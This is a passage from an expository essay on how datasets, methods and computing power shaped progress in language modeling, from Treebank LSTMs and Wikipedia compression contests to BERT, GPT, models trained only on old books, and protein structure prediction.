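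The tuned LSTM also had little more than a third as many weights as Zaremba's large network, while lowering perplexity from 78.4 to 58.3. This comparison uses the large network's count of 66 million weights from *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), which agrees with its layer sizes. Melis and colleagues list it at 24 million.

Part of that improvement came from ideas, notably two from 2016. The first is to use a single table of numbers both for reading words and for predicting them. Removing this alone raised the perplexity from 58.3 to 63.2. The second is to switch off the same units throughout a passage, which makes dropout workable on the connections between words after all. Removing this alone raised the perplexity to 64.5. If the two effects added up, they would account for about 11 of the 20 points, but they probably overlap.

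Tuning accounts for much of the rest. For the two newer designs, the further gain was three to four points, although Melis and colleagues also changed some details of the networks. Their program needed about 1,500 trials to find good settings for the LSTM. If each trial took a day, as Zaremba's large network did, one graphics card would have been busy for four years. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625 trials. (The paper has "nearly 8000", apparently because it calculates 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.)

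This search is hard to classify as either compute or method. It took compute to find which settings work, but once someone has published them, others can train the network without repeating the search. A researcher in 2014 who had known the settings and the two ideas could have trained the same network on the hardware of the day.

### A training set kept small

The larger networks overfit easily, which suggests they were short of data, but the shortage came from the benchmark. Word prediction needs no grammatical annotation, so researchers could have used any text. The first version of the Treebank came out in the same release as three years of the *Wall Street Journal*, about 30 million words, according to the catalog entries for *Treebank-2* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1995) and the machine-parsed collection of 2000. Researchers trained on about 3% of that amount to keep their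 scores comparable with earlier work.

Mikolov and colleagues also measured the effect of more text. They compared n-gram counts alone with counts combined with recurrent networks, testing both on a different set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

| Training words | Counts alone | Counts and recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 |
| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 |
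| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 |
| 37 million | 212 | 133 |

With 6.4 million words, the combination did better than counts with 37 million, so adding the networks helped more than a nearly sixfold increase in data. Unlike attention in parsing, the networks helped more as the training set grew, lowering perplexity by 20% in the first row and 37% in the last. A small benchmark would therefore have understated their promise. These results went against the idea that simple counts on huge collections might be enough, which had been reasonable to think because the computer scientist Joshua Goodman had observed in 2001 that many refinements helped less with more data.

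*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Mikolov, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) offered a training set about 1,000 times the size of the Treebank's. Researchers later trained language models on other text and used the Treebank only as a test. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 35.8 on it in 2019 and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in 2020, without any training on the Treebank benchmark's own 930,000 words. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 7,000 times as many as the tuned LSTM, so the additional text explains only part of the difference in perplexity between them.

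## Wikipedia: from encyclopedia to training text

Anyone can download the complete text of English Wikipedia as a single file. The encyclopedia opened in January 2001. BERT, which Google published in October 2018, was the first network trained largely on Wikipedia to change how most researchers worked. The lag is 17 years, but unlike TIMIT or the Treebank, Wikipedia grew enormously during that time, so the early and later parts of the lag are not comparable.

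| Date | Articles | English words |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | 20,000 | 6 million |
| January 2003 | 100,000 | 30 million |
| March 2005 | 500,000 | 150 million |
| March 2006 | 1 million | 300 million |
| November 2007 | 2.1 million | 631 million |
| Late 2018 | 5.7 million | 2.5 billion |
| 2026 | Over 7 million | About 5 billion |

The word counts for 2007 and 2018 cover the text that two research teams extracted for training. The first four are rough estimates that assume 300 words per article, the average in the 2007 copy. On that assumption, Wikipedia had more than the Treebank's million words within its first year. By early 2003 it had about as much text as the three years of the *Wall Street Journal* released with the Treebank.

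### Networks trained on Wikipedia

| Year | Network | Weights | Text from Wikipedia | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Collobert and Weston's word model | About 5 million in a later version | 631 million words | About 4 weeks on ordinary processors (later version) |
| 2011 | Sutskever, Martens and Hinton's character model | 4.9 million | 100 million characters | 5 days on 8 graphics cards |
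| 2013 | Graves's LSTM | 21.3 million | 96 million bytes | 4 passes, about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations |
| 2018 | BERT, large version | 340 million | 2.5 billion words | 4 days on 64 of Google's own AI chips |

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008), Collobert and Weston trained a network to tell real 11-word passages from copies with a random word in the middle, a task that requires no labels. The network learned word vectors that also helped with labeled tasks. On one of these, marking who did what to whom in a sentence, the error rate fell from about 17% to about 14%. Computing power limited how much data they could use. In a longer account from 2011, they and four colleagues remarked that with computers ten times faster they would probably have found uses for ten times as much data.

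In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a network to predict text one character at a time. Their training procedure estimated how quickly the error's rates of change were themselves changing, which makes each adjustment better but requires much more computation. Two years later, Graves needed only ordinary backpropagation and LSTM cells. At their rated speed, the eight graphics cards used in 2011 could have done all of his network's calculations in a few hours, so the main improvement, at least between those two experiments, was in the method.

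### Why compression and prediction are the same problem

In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, with James Bowery and Matt Mahoney, began a contest to compress the first 100 million bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March of that year. Entries must restore the file exactly. The contest made the encyclopedia a benchmark for text prediction, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

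Arithmetic coding makes the connection:

1. A model gives each possible next character a probability, based on the text so far.
2. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one per character, each as wide as that character's probability.
3. It keeps the slice for the character that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.
4. It stores a binary number that lies inside the final slice.

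Suppose a model gives the three characters of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The final slice has a width of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1, and identifying a slice that narrow takes about log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. To decompress the text, the program runs the same model, obtains the same slices and finds the one that contains the stored number.

A character with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so doubling the probability saves one bit. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip* that the total number of bits is exactly the loss that a language model minimizes in training. Bits per character also convert to perplexity. The Treebank's test words average about 5.6 characters, so 1.25 bits per character comes to 7 bits per word, or a perplexity of 2⁷ = 128.

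Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that ideal compression of text would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that written English contains about 1 bit of information per character, but this estimate can't be used directly as a compression target for the Wikipedia file because the file also contains web addresses, formatting marks and words in other languages.

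### The record since 2006

The rules of the Hutter Prize add the size of the program to the size of the compressed file and forbid any outside files or dictionaries. An entrant can still use knowledge from other text, but every byte of it counts toward the total. Outside data is therefore much less of a problem than with an ordinary fixed training set. The current rules also forbid graphics cards and limit entries to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on a test machine. In 2020 the organizers moved the contest to the first billion bytes of the same copy.

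Mahoney keeps a separate ranking without hardware limits. The figures below come from file sizes reported by the Hutter Prize (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*), Mahoney (*Large Text Compression Benchmark*), and Tommy He. They count each byte as a character and include the size of the program.

| Date | Program | File | Hardware limits | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (starting point) | 100 million bytes | Yes | 1.466 |
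| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | 100 million bytes | Yes | 1.366 |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | 100 million bytes | Yes | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | 100 million bytes | Yes | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | 100 million bytes | Yes | 1.223 |
| By March 2026 | cmix | 100 million bytes | No | 1.192 |
| July 2019 | phda9 (starting point) | 1 billion bytes | Yes | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | starlit | 1 billion bytes | Yes | 0.923 |
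| July 2023 | fast cmix | 1 billion bytes | Yes | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 1 billion bytes | Yes | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 1 billion bytes | Yes | 0.886 |
| By March 2026 | cmix | 1 billion bytes | No | 0.866 |
| By March 2026 | nncp | 1 billion bytes | No | 0.858 |
| September 2026 | tufazip | 1 billion bytes | No | 0.843 |

The drop from 1.223 to 0.933 reflects the change to a larger file, not progress in compression. In Mahoney's ranking, the same version of phda9 compresses the small file to about 1.20 bits per character and the large one to 0.93. A program that learns as it compresses has ten times as much text to learn from in the large file, though the additional text may also be easier to predict.

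Alexander Rhatushnyak won the first prize with a clearly better method. Between March and September 2006, he cut the total size by 6.8% using the same five hours of computing and only slightly more memory. Programs like his combine many simple predictors, most of which count what followed similar passages earlier in the file, and a small neural network learns how much weight to give each one. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, noted that the winners had been predicting the next token since 2006, long before it became fashionable.

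Larger neural networks came later, and the hardware limits still restrict them. In *cmix-obias*, a recent prize entry, a 76% speedup left time for a larger LSTM. Without the limits, the transformer nncp needs 0.858 bits per character on this file. The best LSTM in Mahoney's ranking, jax-compress, needs 0.907, so a network type from 1997 comes within 6% of the newer design when run on modern machines.

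Tufazip is a transformer with 163 million weights, which would fill about 650 MB at four bytes each. The compressed file leaves them out. The network starts from a much smaller set of trained weights, stored in 4.33 MB, and learns the rest as it compresses the text. The decompressor repeats this learning step by step. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that this takes about a week on two NVIDIA B200 processors. Tufazip ranked second when Tommy He submitted it in September 2026, but by late November about a dozen programs that combine neural networks with other predictors could beat it.

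All that computing makes the total only 5% smaller than the best prize entry on the list. Outside text seems to help much more. Tacconelli (2026) compressed the 100-million-byte file to 0.94 bits per character with a language model already trained on other text, compared with 1.19 for cmix. The model's weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the original file, so this could never win the prize. Its training data also quite possibly included much of the file, since Wikipedia is a standard source. The model did well on a document published after its training ended, so it can predict new text, but that result doesn't show how much of the Wikipedia score came from memorization.

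Overfitting is also a problem for the contest, as is usual with old benchmarks, and the rules explicitly allow programs tuned to this one file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the programs learn syntax and meaning "or just formatting", and suspects that the more recent ones are overfit to the file.

### Graves's network and a shortage that depended on the dataset

In 2013, Graves trained a network on the first 96 million bytes of the prize's data and tested it on the last 4 million. The network had seven layers of 700 LSTM cells. He fed it the text in order and cleared its memory cells only every 10,000 bytes, so that it could use an article's earlier paragraphs.

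Graves concluded that the network had underfit its training text, even though it needed 1.42 bits per character there and 1.67 on the test text, a gap usually taken as a sign of overfitting. When he let the network keep adjusting its weights as it processed the test text, still only once, the test figure fell to 1.33. A network that had mainly memorized its training text should not do better on new text than on text it has processed four times.

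Much of the gap between 1.67 and 1.33 probably comes from changes of subject. Shortly before the end of training, the network trained on an article about intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the text it then generated was full of missiles. With its weights fixed at that point, it was poorly suited to predicting articles on anything else. Graves also warned that some stretches of the file are easier to predict than others, so the comparison of 1.33 with 1.42 isn't conclusive. A 2019 result shows more clearly that the file contained far more than Graves's network could learn from it. Transformer-XL, a transformer with 277 million weights, trained on 90 million bytes of the same file and, with its weights fixed, needed only 0.99 bits per character on held-out text.

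On the Treebank, his networks of the same kind, from the same year, overfit because they had too little data. The fairest comparison is with his smaller Treebank network, which also predicted single characters. It had 4.3 million weights for about 5.2 million characters of training text, or 0.8 weights per character, while the Wikipedia network had 0.2. The Wikipedia network was too small for its dataset, and since a larger network takes longer to train, this was at least partly due to a shortage of compute.

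Graves's result also came close to the compression record. The prize winner at the time needed 1.28 bits per character, including the whole file and the program. Graves's figure of 1.33 covered only the last 4% of the file and left out the network's weights, which at four bytes each would have taken up 85 MB, more than five times the winner's total. He thought a larger network or more data might make the generated text more realistic, but considered it "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the physical world.

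### What BERT added

Devlin, Chang and colleagues described BERT in *BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding* (2018). About three quarters of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, and the rest came from BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books.

An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it. In "She sat down on the bank of the river", the words before "bank" would fit "chair" or "sofa" equally well, and the evidence for "bank" comes afterward. BERT's training task lets the network use the words on both sides. The program selects 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a special marker. It replaces a tenth of the selected tokens with random ones and leaves another tenth unchanged, so that the network can't rely on the marker to tell which words matter. The network must then predict the original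 tokens. Afterward, researchers add a small output layer and train the whole network briefly on a labeled task.

This closely resembles what Collobert and Weston did in 2008. They too used the words on both sides of a gap, but their network took in only 11 words at a time and learned one fixed vector per word. BERT takes up to 512 tokens and, like ELMo, gives a word different vectors in different sentences. The transformer makes this practical on parallel hardware because it can process all the positions in a passage at once, while a recurrent network must process them one at a time.

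Devlin and colleagues trained several versions on the same text, which gives some idea of what each change contributed. For question answering, predicting hidden words gave an F1 of 87.9, compared with 77.8 for predicting words from left to right. The advantage was much smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another, at 83.9% correct against 82.1%. Size mattered more on that task. A version with 3 layers got 77.9% right, one with 12 layers got 84.4%, and one with 24 wider layers got 86.6%.

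With this task, the network learns from only 15% of the tokens in each pass, so it needs more passes than a model that predicts every word. BERT made about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words.

### The machines of 2008

By the rule of six operations per weight per word, training the large version of BERT took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A good graphics card of 2008 would have needed more than nine years at its rated speed of roughly 0.9 trillion operations a second. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer that year, could have finished in three or four days, but researchers would not have been given access to it to train a model to fill in missing words. The smaller version, with 110 million weights, would have taken ten graphics cards about four months at full speed, and probably a year or more in practice. It would also have barely fit on each card, which had only about 1 GB of memory.

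A simpler form of pre-training was feasible by 2008, though. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Howard and Ruder trained an LSTM to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then adapted it to classify texts such as movie reviews. On some of these tasks, with 100 labeled examples, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. One pass through the Wikipedia text takes around 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. A 2008 graphics card running at a tenth of its rated speed would have needed about two and a half days per pass, or less than a month for ten passes. Wikipedia had that much text by about 2005, and LSTMs already existed by then.

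A researcher in 2008 lacked the necessary techniques. Howard and Ruder relied on dropout for LSTM networks, on years of tuning by others, and on their own schedule for adapting the layers gradually so that the network did not forget what it had learned. None of this needed new data. Pre-training with LSTM networks therefore seems to have been delayed mainly by a lack of methods, while BERT was also delayed by a lack of compute.

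### Was Wikipedia large enough?

The evidence suggests that the amount of text was not the main limit on a model of BERT's size, so Wikipedia's early availability matters even though it was far too small for the general-purpose models that came later. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, retrained the large version of BERT on nearly the same text, with better settings and about three times the computation. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.6% to 89.0%. Using ten times as much text for the same number of steps added another 0.3 points, and training five times as long on the larger collection added 0.9 more.

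The objection is much stronger for larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has about 500 times as many weights as the large BERT and was trained on 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia contained about 3 billion, so it would have had to be repeated 100 times to fill the training run. It made up only 0.6% of the text OpenAI had collected, but the company sampled it more often because of its quality, which raised its share of training to 3%. In the main training mixture for OLMo 2, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for 3.7 billion of 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 0.1%. Nearly all the rest comes from web pages.

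## Digitized books: scanned early, trained on late

By the end of 2010, Google had scanned more than 15 million books. If they averaged 96,000 words, like the 5.2 million whose vocabulary Google and Harvard researchers analyzed that year, they contained about 1.4 trillion words, several times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 ten years later. But hardly anyone outside Google could train a program on them, and the text of scanned books can take decades to be released.

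### From the shelf to a training file

Harvard's books show each stage. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, describe what happened to them.

1. Google began photographing the volumes in 2006 and eventually produced about 394 million page images.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turned the images into text. Google's own quality score for the result averages 88 out of 100.
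3. A Harvard team downloaded the files from Google, which took at least 15 days.
4. The team cleaned the text. OCR keeps the hyphens at line breaks and drops page numbers and running titles into the middle of sentences. A language model labeled 235,168 sample lines as paragraph text, headings, page numbers and so on. A small classifier learned from these labels and sorted 18.4 billion lines, which helped another program rejoin the paragraphs. The classifier was right only 71% of the time on held-back lines. The run took about five days on one Apple chip.
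5. The team looked up each volume's copyright status and released 983,004 volumes in June 2025.

Computing therefore took up a few weeks of a 19-year wait. Copyright explains part of the rest, since authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 and the case lasted a decade. But 91% of the volumes on Harvard's list had no known copyright restriction, and only 1.6% were definitely under copyright. Contracts mattered too, such as Google's published agreement with the University of Michigan, which required the library to restrict automated downloading. Demand was probably also low, because before about 2018 few people had a method that could make good use of so much text.

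Project Gutenberg had none of these obstacles, but it grew slowly at first. Its founder, Michael Hart, typed the Declaration of Independence into a University of Illinois mainframe in 1971, and by 1989 the collection had only ten texts. Scanners and volunteer proofreaders then sped up the work.

| Collection | Start | Books | Text | Access for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 1971 | 10,000 in 2003, over 50,000 in 2018 | About 0.7 billion words in 2003, 3 billion in 2018 | Full text from the start |
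| Google Books | 2004 | 15 million in 2010, over 40 million in 2019 | About 1.4 trillion words in 2010 | Searches, and single copies of older books |
| HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries | 2008 | Over 2 million at launch | About 0.2 trillion words at launch | Online reading; bulk analysis through a research center founded in 2011 |
| Google n-gram counts | 2010 | 5.2 million | 500 billion words | Counts of phrases of up to five words |
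| BookCorpus | 2015 | 11,038 | 985 million words | Full text, later withdrawn |
| Institutional Books | 2025 | 983,004 | 242 billion tokens | Full text for noncommercial use |

The figures for Google Books and HathiTrust assume 96,000 words per book. The 2003 figure for Gutenberg assumes 69,000, the average in PG-19, a large set of Gutenberg books that DeepMind prepared in 2019.

### What books add to single sentences

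The n-gram counts come from half a trillion words, but they cover phrases of at most five words and omit any that occurred fewer than 40 times. Suppose a traveler in a novel leaves his umbrella at an inn, and two paragraphs later the innkeeper runs after him and hands him "the ...". The four words before the gap would fit a hat, a letter or a bill equally well. Only the earlier paragraph makes "umbrella" likely, and a model that never trains on whole passages can't learn to use that kind of context.

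Shuffled sentences have nearly the same defect. The One Billion Word Benchmark is about as large as BookCorpus, but its sentences are in random order. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave this as a reason for training GPT, their 2018 language model, on BookCorpus instead. But GPT could take in only 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page and a half, so any source with passages that long would have met the requirement, including long Wikipedia articles.

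### GPT and BookCorpus

In 2015, researchers in Toronto and at MIT assembled BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published novels from the web, for a project matching novels with their film versions. That year, some of the same people used the books to train a recurrent network to predict neighboring sentences, before GPT was trained on them.

GPT is a transformer with 12 layers and 117 million weights. Pre-training adjusts the weights to maximize

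Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is a token and k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use. In other words, it raises the probability of each token in the books, given what came before. The researchers then trained the network on a labeled task in the way described for BERT, except that it also kept practicing next-token prediction, with half the weight of the main task.

Pre-training took 100 passes through the books and a month on eight graphics cards. GPT then set records on nine of twelve language tests. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from 77.6% for the best earlier system. On reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, where long passages matter less, accuracy rose only 1.5 points, to 82.1%.

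The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system, one at a time. The full system averaged 74.7 across the tests. The same transformer averaged 59.9 without pre-training, and a pre-trained LSTM averaged 69.1. Pre-training on books therefore contributed more than the new network design, and researchers could have trained an LSTM on books years earlier.

### Was BookCorpus the missing input?

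Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent audited BookCorpus in 2021 and found thousands of duplicates and only 7,185 distinct books. At the corpus's average book length, those total about 640 million words. Project Gutenberg passed that amount around 2003 and held more than four times as much by 2018. By then, enough text to train a model of GPT's size had been available for about fifteen years.

Compute was a much bigger obstacle. OpenAI estimated that training GPT took about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, based on the number of graphics cards and how heavily they were used. A fast desktop processor of 2003, with a peak of about 12 billion operations a second, would have needed more than 200 years to do that many. A good graphics card of 2008 would have needed about three years at full speed.

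Gutenberg's books may be the wrong kind of text, since most are more than a century old and GPT's tests are in modern English. BookCorpus may have helped because its novels were recent, in which case word count would be the wrong measure.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have since trained large models only on old text, though not to settle this question. Historians want a model that writes as people did at the time, and economists want to test forecasts without hindsight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a similar project for classical Chinese, points out that fine-tuning a modern model on old books doesn't give it a real cut-off date, because its weights already contain later knowledge.

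Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) describe an early example in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They trained GPT-1914 on 26.5 billion tokens from HathiTrust books published between 1880 and 1914. The model has 774 million weights, more than six times as many as GPT. Training took 90 hours on eight graphics cards, and they put the cost at $1,440. GPT-1914 imitated period style much better than a modern model did, but its passages were less coherent.

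Ranke-4B, by Daniel Göttlich and colleagues at the universities of Zurich and Cologne, is larger. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which applies the same idea to Polish, it is a family of models with 4 billion weights, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Institutional Books supplied 97.7% of this text. Because they had so little text, they made 2.6 passes through it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that Radford is the Alec Radford who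 worked on GPT, and that works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on present-day web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. This is close to the experiment the objection calls for, because only the text differs. The twin did better on average, but talkie did about as well on basic language understanding and working with numbers. The overall gap shrank by roughly half once the researchers removed questions nobody could have answered in 1930.

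Luo and colleagues compared the models with two modern ones, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 2025. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 25%. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. For the last column, a language model rewrote some of the questions in old-fashioned prose.

| Model | Weights | School science, easy questions | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older prose |
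|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

On the original questions, talkie scored only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, despite having more than eight times as many weights. With the questions in older prose, it beat GPT-2 XL by 11 points and came within two points of Qwen3-4B. Much of the apparent weakness of old text therefore comes from testing the models in a style they hadn't trained on. The weak science scores are harder to explain this way, although talkie still beats GPT-2 XL on them.

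### Scanning errors

Poor transcription also holds these models back. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With equal compute, models trained on conventional OCR reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple rules for removing garbled characters raised this to about 70%. In their sample page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" comes out as "Emerald Cit4", and stray marks interrupt most lines.

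These percentages make Project Gutenberg more valuable than its size suggests, because people have proofread its books. They also mean that a collection from one of the big scanning projects may have existed since 2006 in a form that wasted much of the compute used to train on it. Newer OCR systems, built on language models, make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. Those insertions would do little harm in ordinary training, but they defeat the purpose of a model whose training data stops at 1930.

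### Leaked later text

Later facts also get in through library stamps and catalog entries, editors' introductions, and wrong dates in records. In an online forum discussion of this risk for Ranke-4B (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, one of its developers, wrote that the team drops documents whose dates are uncertain in the source and uses the latest date when there are several.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to catalog entries for journals or other series. The date in such an entry may be the year the series began, so all later volumes pass a filter meant to exclude them.

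To measure leakage, they asked the models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie correctly dated and described 34.5% of the events from before its cut-off and none of the 1,025 later ones. TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones. But the test misses a good deal of leakage. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model that fails on most events from before its cut-off may also have trained on many later ones without being able to recall them.

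The leaks are too few to account for talkie's general command of English, so old text seems to be enough for a modern method to produce a model about as capable as a 2019 language model. The chat versions are weaker evidence than the plain ones in the table of scores, because Levine and colleagues used present-day Claude models to judge and improve talkie's answers. It is unknown how capable a model trained on old text could become, but Levine and colleagues estimate that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, which they think would be enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

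Outside researchers could not have built talkie in 2003 because most of its text was still on paper or microfilm, whereas GPT would have needed only what Gutenberg already had. By 2010, Google had more than enough scanned text, but it had no transformer and would also have needed an extraordinary computer. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, which would have occupied the 2008 supercomputer Roadrunner for nearly eight months at full speed.

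### Could a model from 1911 derive general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder use for such models, which is to train one only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). All the training text would be more than a century old, so a success would be an extreme case of data existing long before the method and computing power needed to exploit it.

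Early attempts to get models trained on old text to rediscover modern physics have mostly failed. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"), describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually only imitated the language of old physics. Hla's prompts also gave away part of the answer, since the elevator was one of Einstein's own steps toward general relativity. *GPT-1905* has a later starting point, with about 40 billion tokens of training text from just before special relativity.

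These failures are weak evidence about larger models. In the test by Luo and colleagues, Hla's GPT-1900 correctly dated and described only 5.6% of the historical events before its cut-off. Levine and colleagues tried an easier task of the same kind. They showed their old-text models a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. All the correct programs were about this simple, but the success rate rose slowly with compute.

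Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a different ability is missing. Experimental data on gravity was too scarce in Einstein's day for anyone to infer his theory from patterns in the data. Zahavy says a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but not leap to the assumptions themselves. If so, more old text wouldn't help. 张 reports an experiment that supports part of this. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on plentiful data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law for different systems.

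But a model trained up to 1911 would have more than measurements to work from. Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. The claim that language models cannot make such leaps at all has also looked weaker since May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called that a real conceptual advance, though it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

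A fair test would also need text that the English-only models lack, because Einstein wrote his early papers in German and much of the geometry was in German, French or Italian. It would need accurate dates too, especially for scientific journals. If a catalog gives only the year a journal began, a 1916 volume containing the finished theory can end up in the training set.

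## Protein structures and weather records

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures measured by experiment, opened in 1971. In 2020, 49 years later, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 won the field's structure prediction contest by a wide margin. Weather services also had decades of observations when neural networks first matched their best forecasts in 2022.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to read from the gene. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that measuring the shape of a single protein can take months or years. Biologists have therefore long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence.

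### An archive that grew 25,000-fold

The Protein Data Bank started with seven structures. Researchers at the time had to mail each other boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*. They already had a possible use for the collection in mind, predicting new structures from known ones, an idea that *The data universe of structural biology* traces to the 1960s.

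The archive grew fastest in the 1990s, when it expanded about 27-fold. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* (Burley, 2021) attributes this growth to better X-ray sources, the freezing of crystals during measurement, easier production of proteins in bacteria and two other technical advances. Journals and funders also began to require scientists to deposit their structures, a step that had been voluntary.

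Since 1994, research groups have tested their prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organizers send out sequences whose structures are not yet public, and entrants usually have three weeks to reply. Nobody can tune a program to these proteins, so CASP avoids one weakness of MNIST and the Treebank. But entrants in each round could train on a larger archive than before, so a better score might come from the extra data.

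To compute the usual score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one. They find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide) and average the four percentages. A prediction with 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% scores 65. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues put random guesses at around 20, the right overall shape at around 50, and models as accurate as experimental ones above 95. The contest's organizers set the last threshold at about 90, because measured structures contain errors too.

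The entries in the table come from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. Many entries show the same protein under different conditions, so for the next column RCSB PDB groups sequences that are at least 95% identical and counts each group once. The scores are for the best predictions, as reported by Lupas and colleagues and by Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*.

| Year | Entries | Distinct sequences | Score, all proteins | Score, hardest proteins |
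|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 13 | 13 | | |
| 1990 | 507 | 232 | | |
| 1994 | 2,871 | 1,078 | 47 | Essentially random |
| 1999 | 10,959 | 4,175 | | |
| 2002 | 19,387 | 7,548 | About 60 | |
| 2004 | 28,680 | 11,508 | | |
| 2016 | 125,100 | 51,211 | About 60 | About 40 |
| 2018 | 147,330 | 59,932 | | Over 60 |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 70,490 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| 2025 | 246,045 | 98,601 | | |

Between 2002 and 2016 the archive grew more than sixfold while the scores hardly changed. This is fairly strong evidence that more structures alone would not have solved the problem, but it somewhat understates their value, because the organizers grade a protein's difficulty by its resemblance to known structures. Each new structure makes its relatives easier to predict, and those relatives then no longer count among the hardest proteins.

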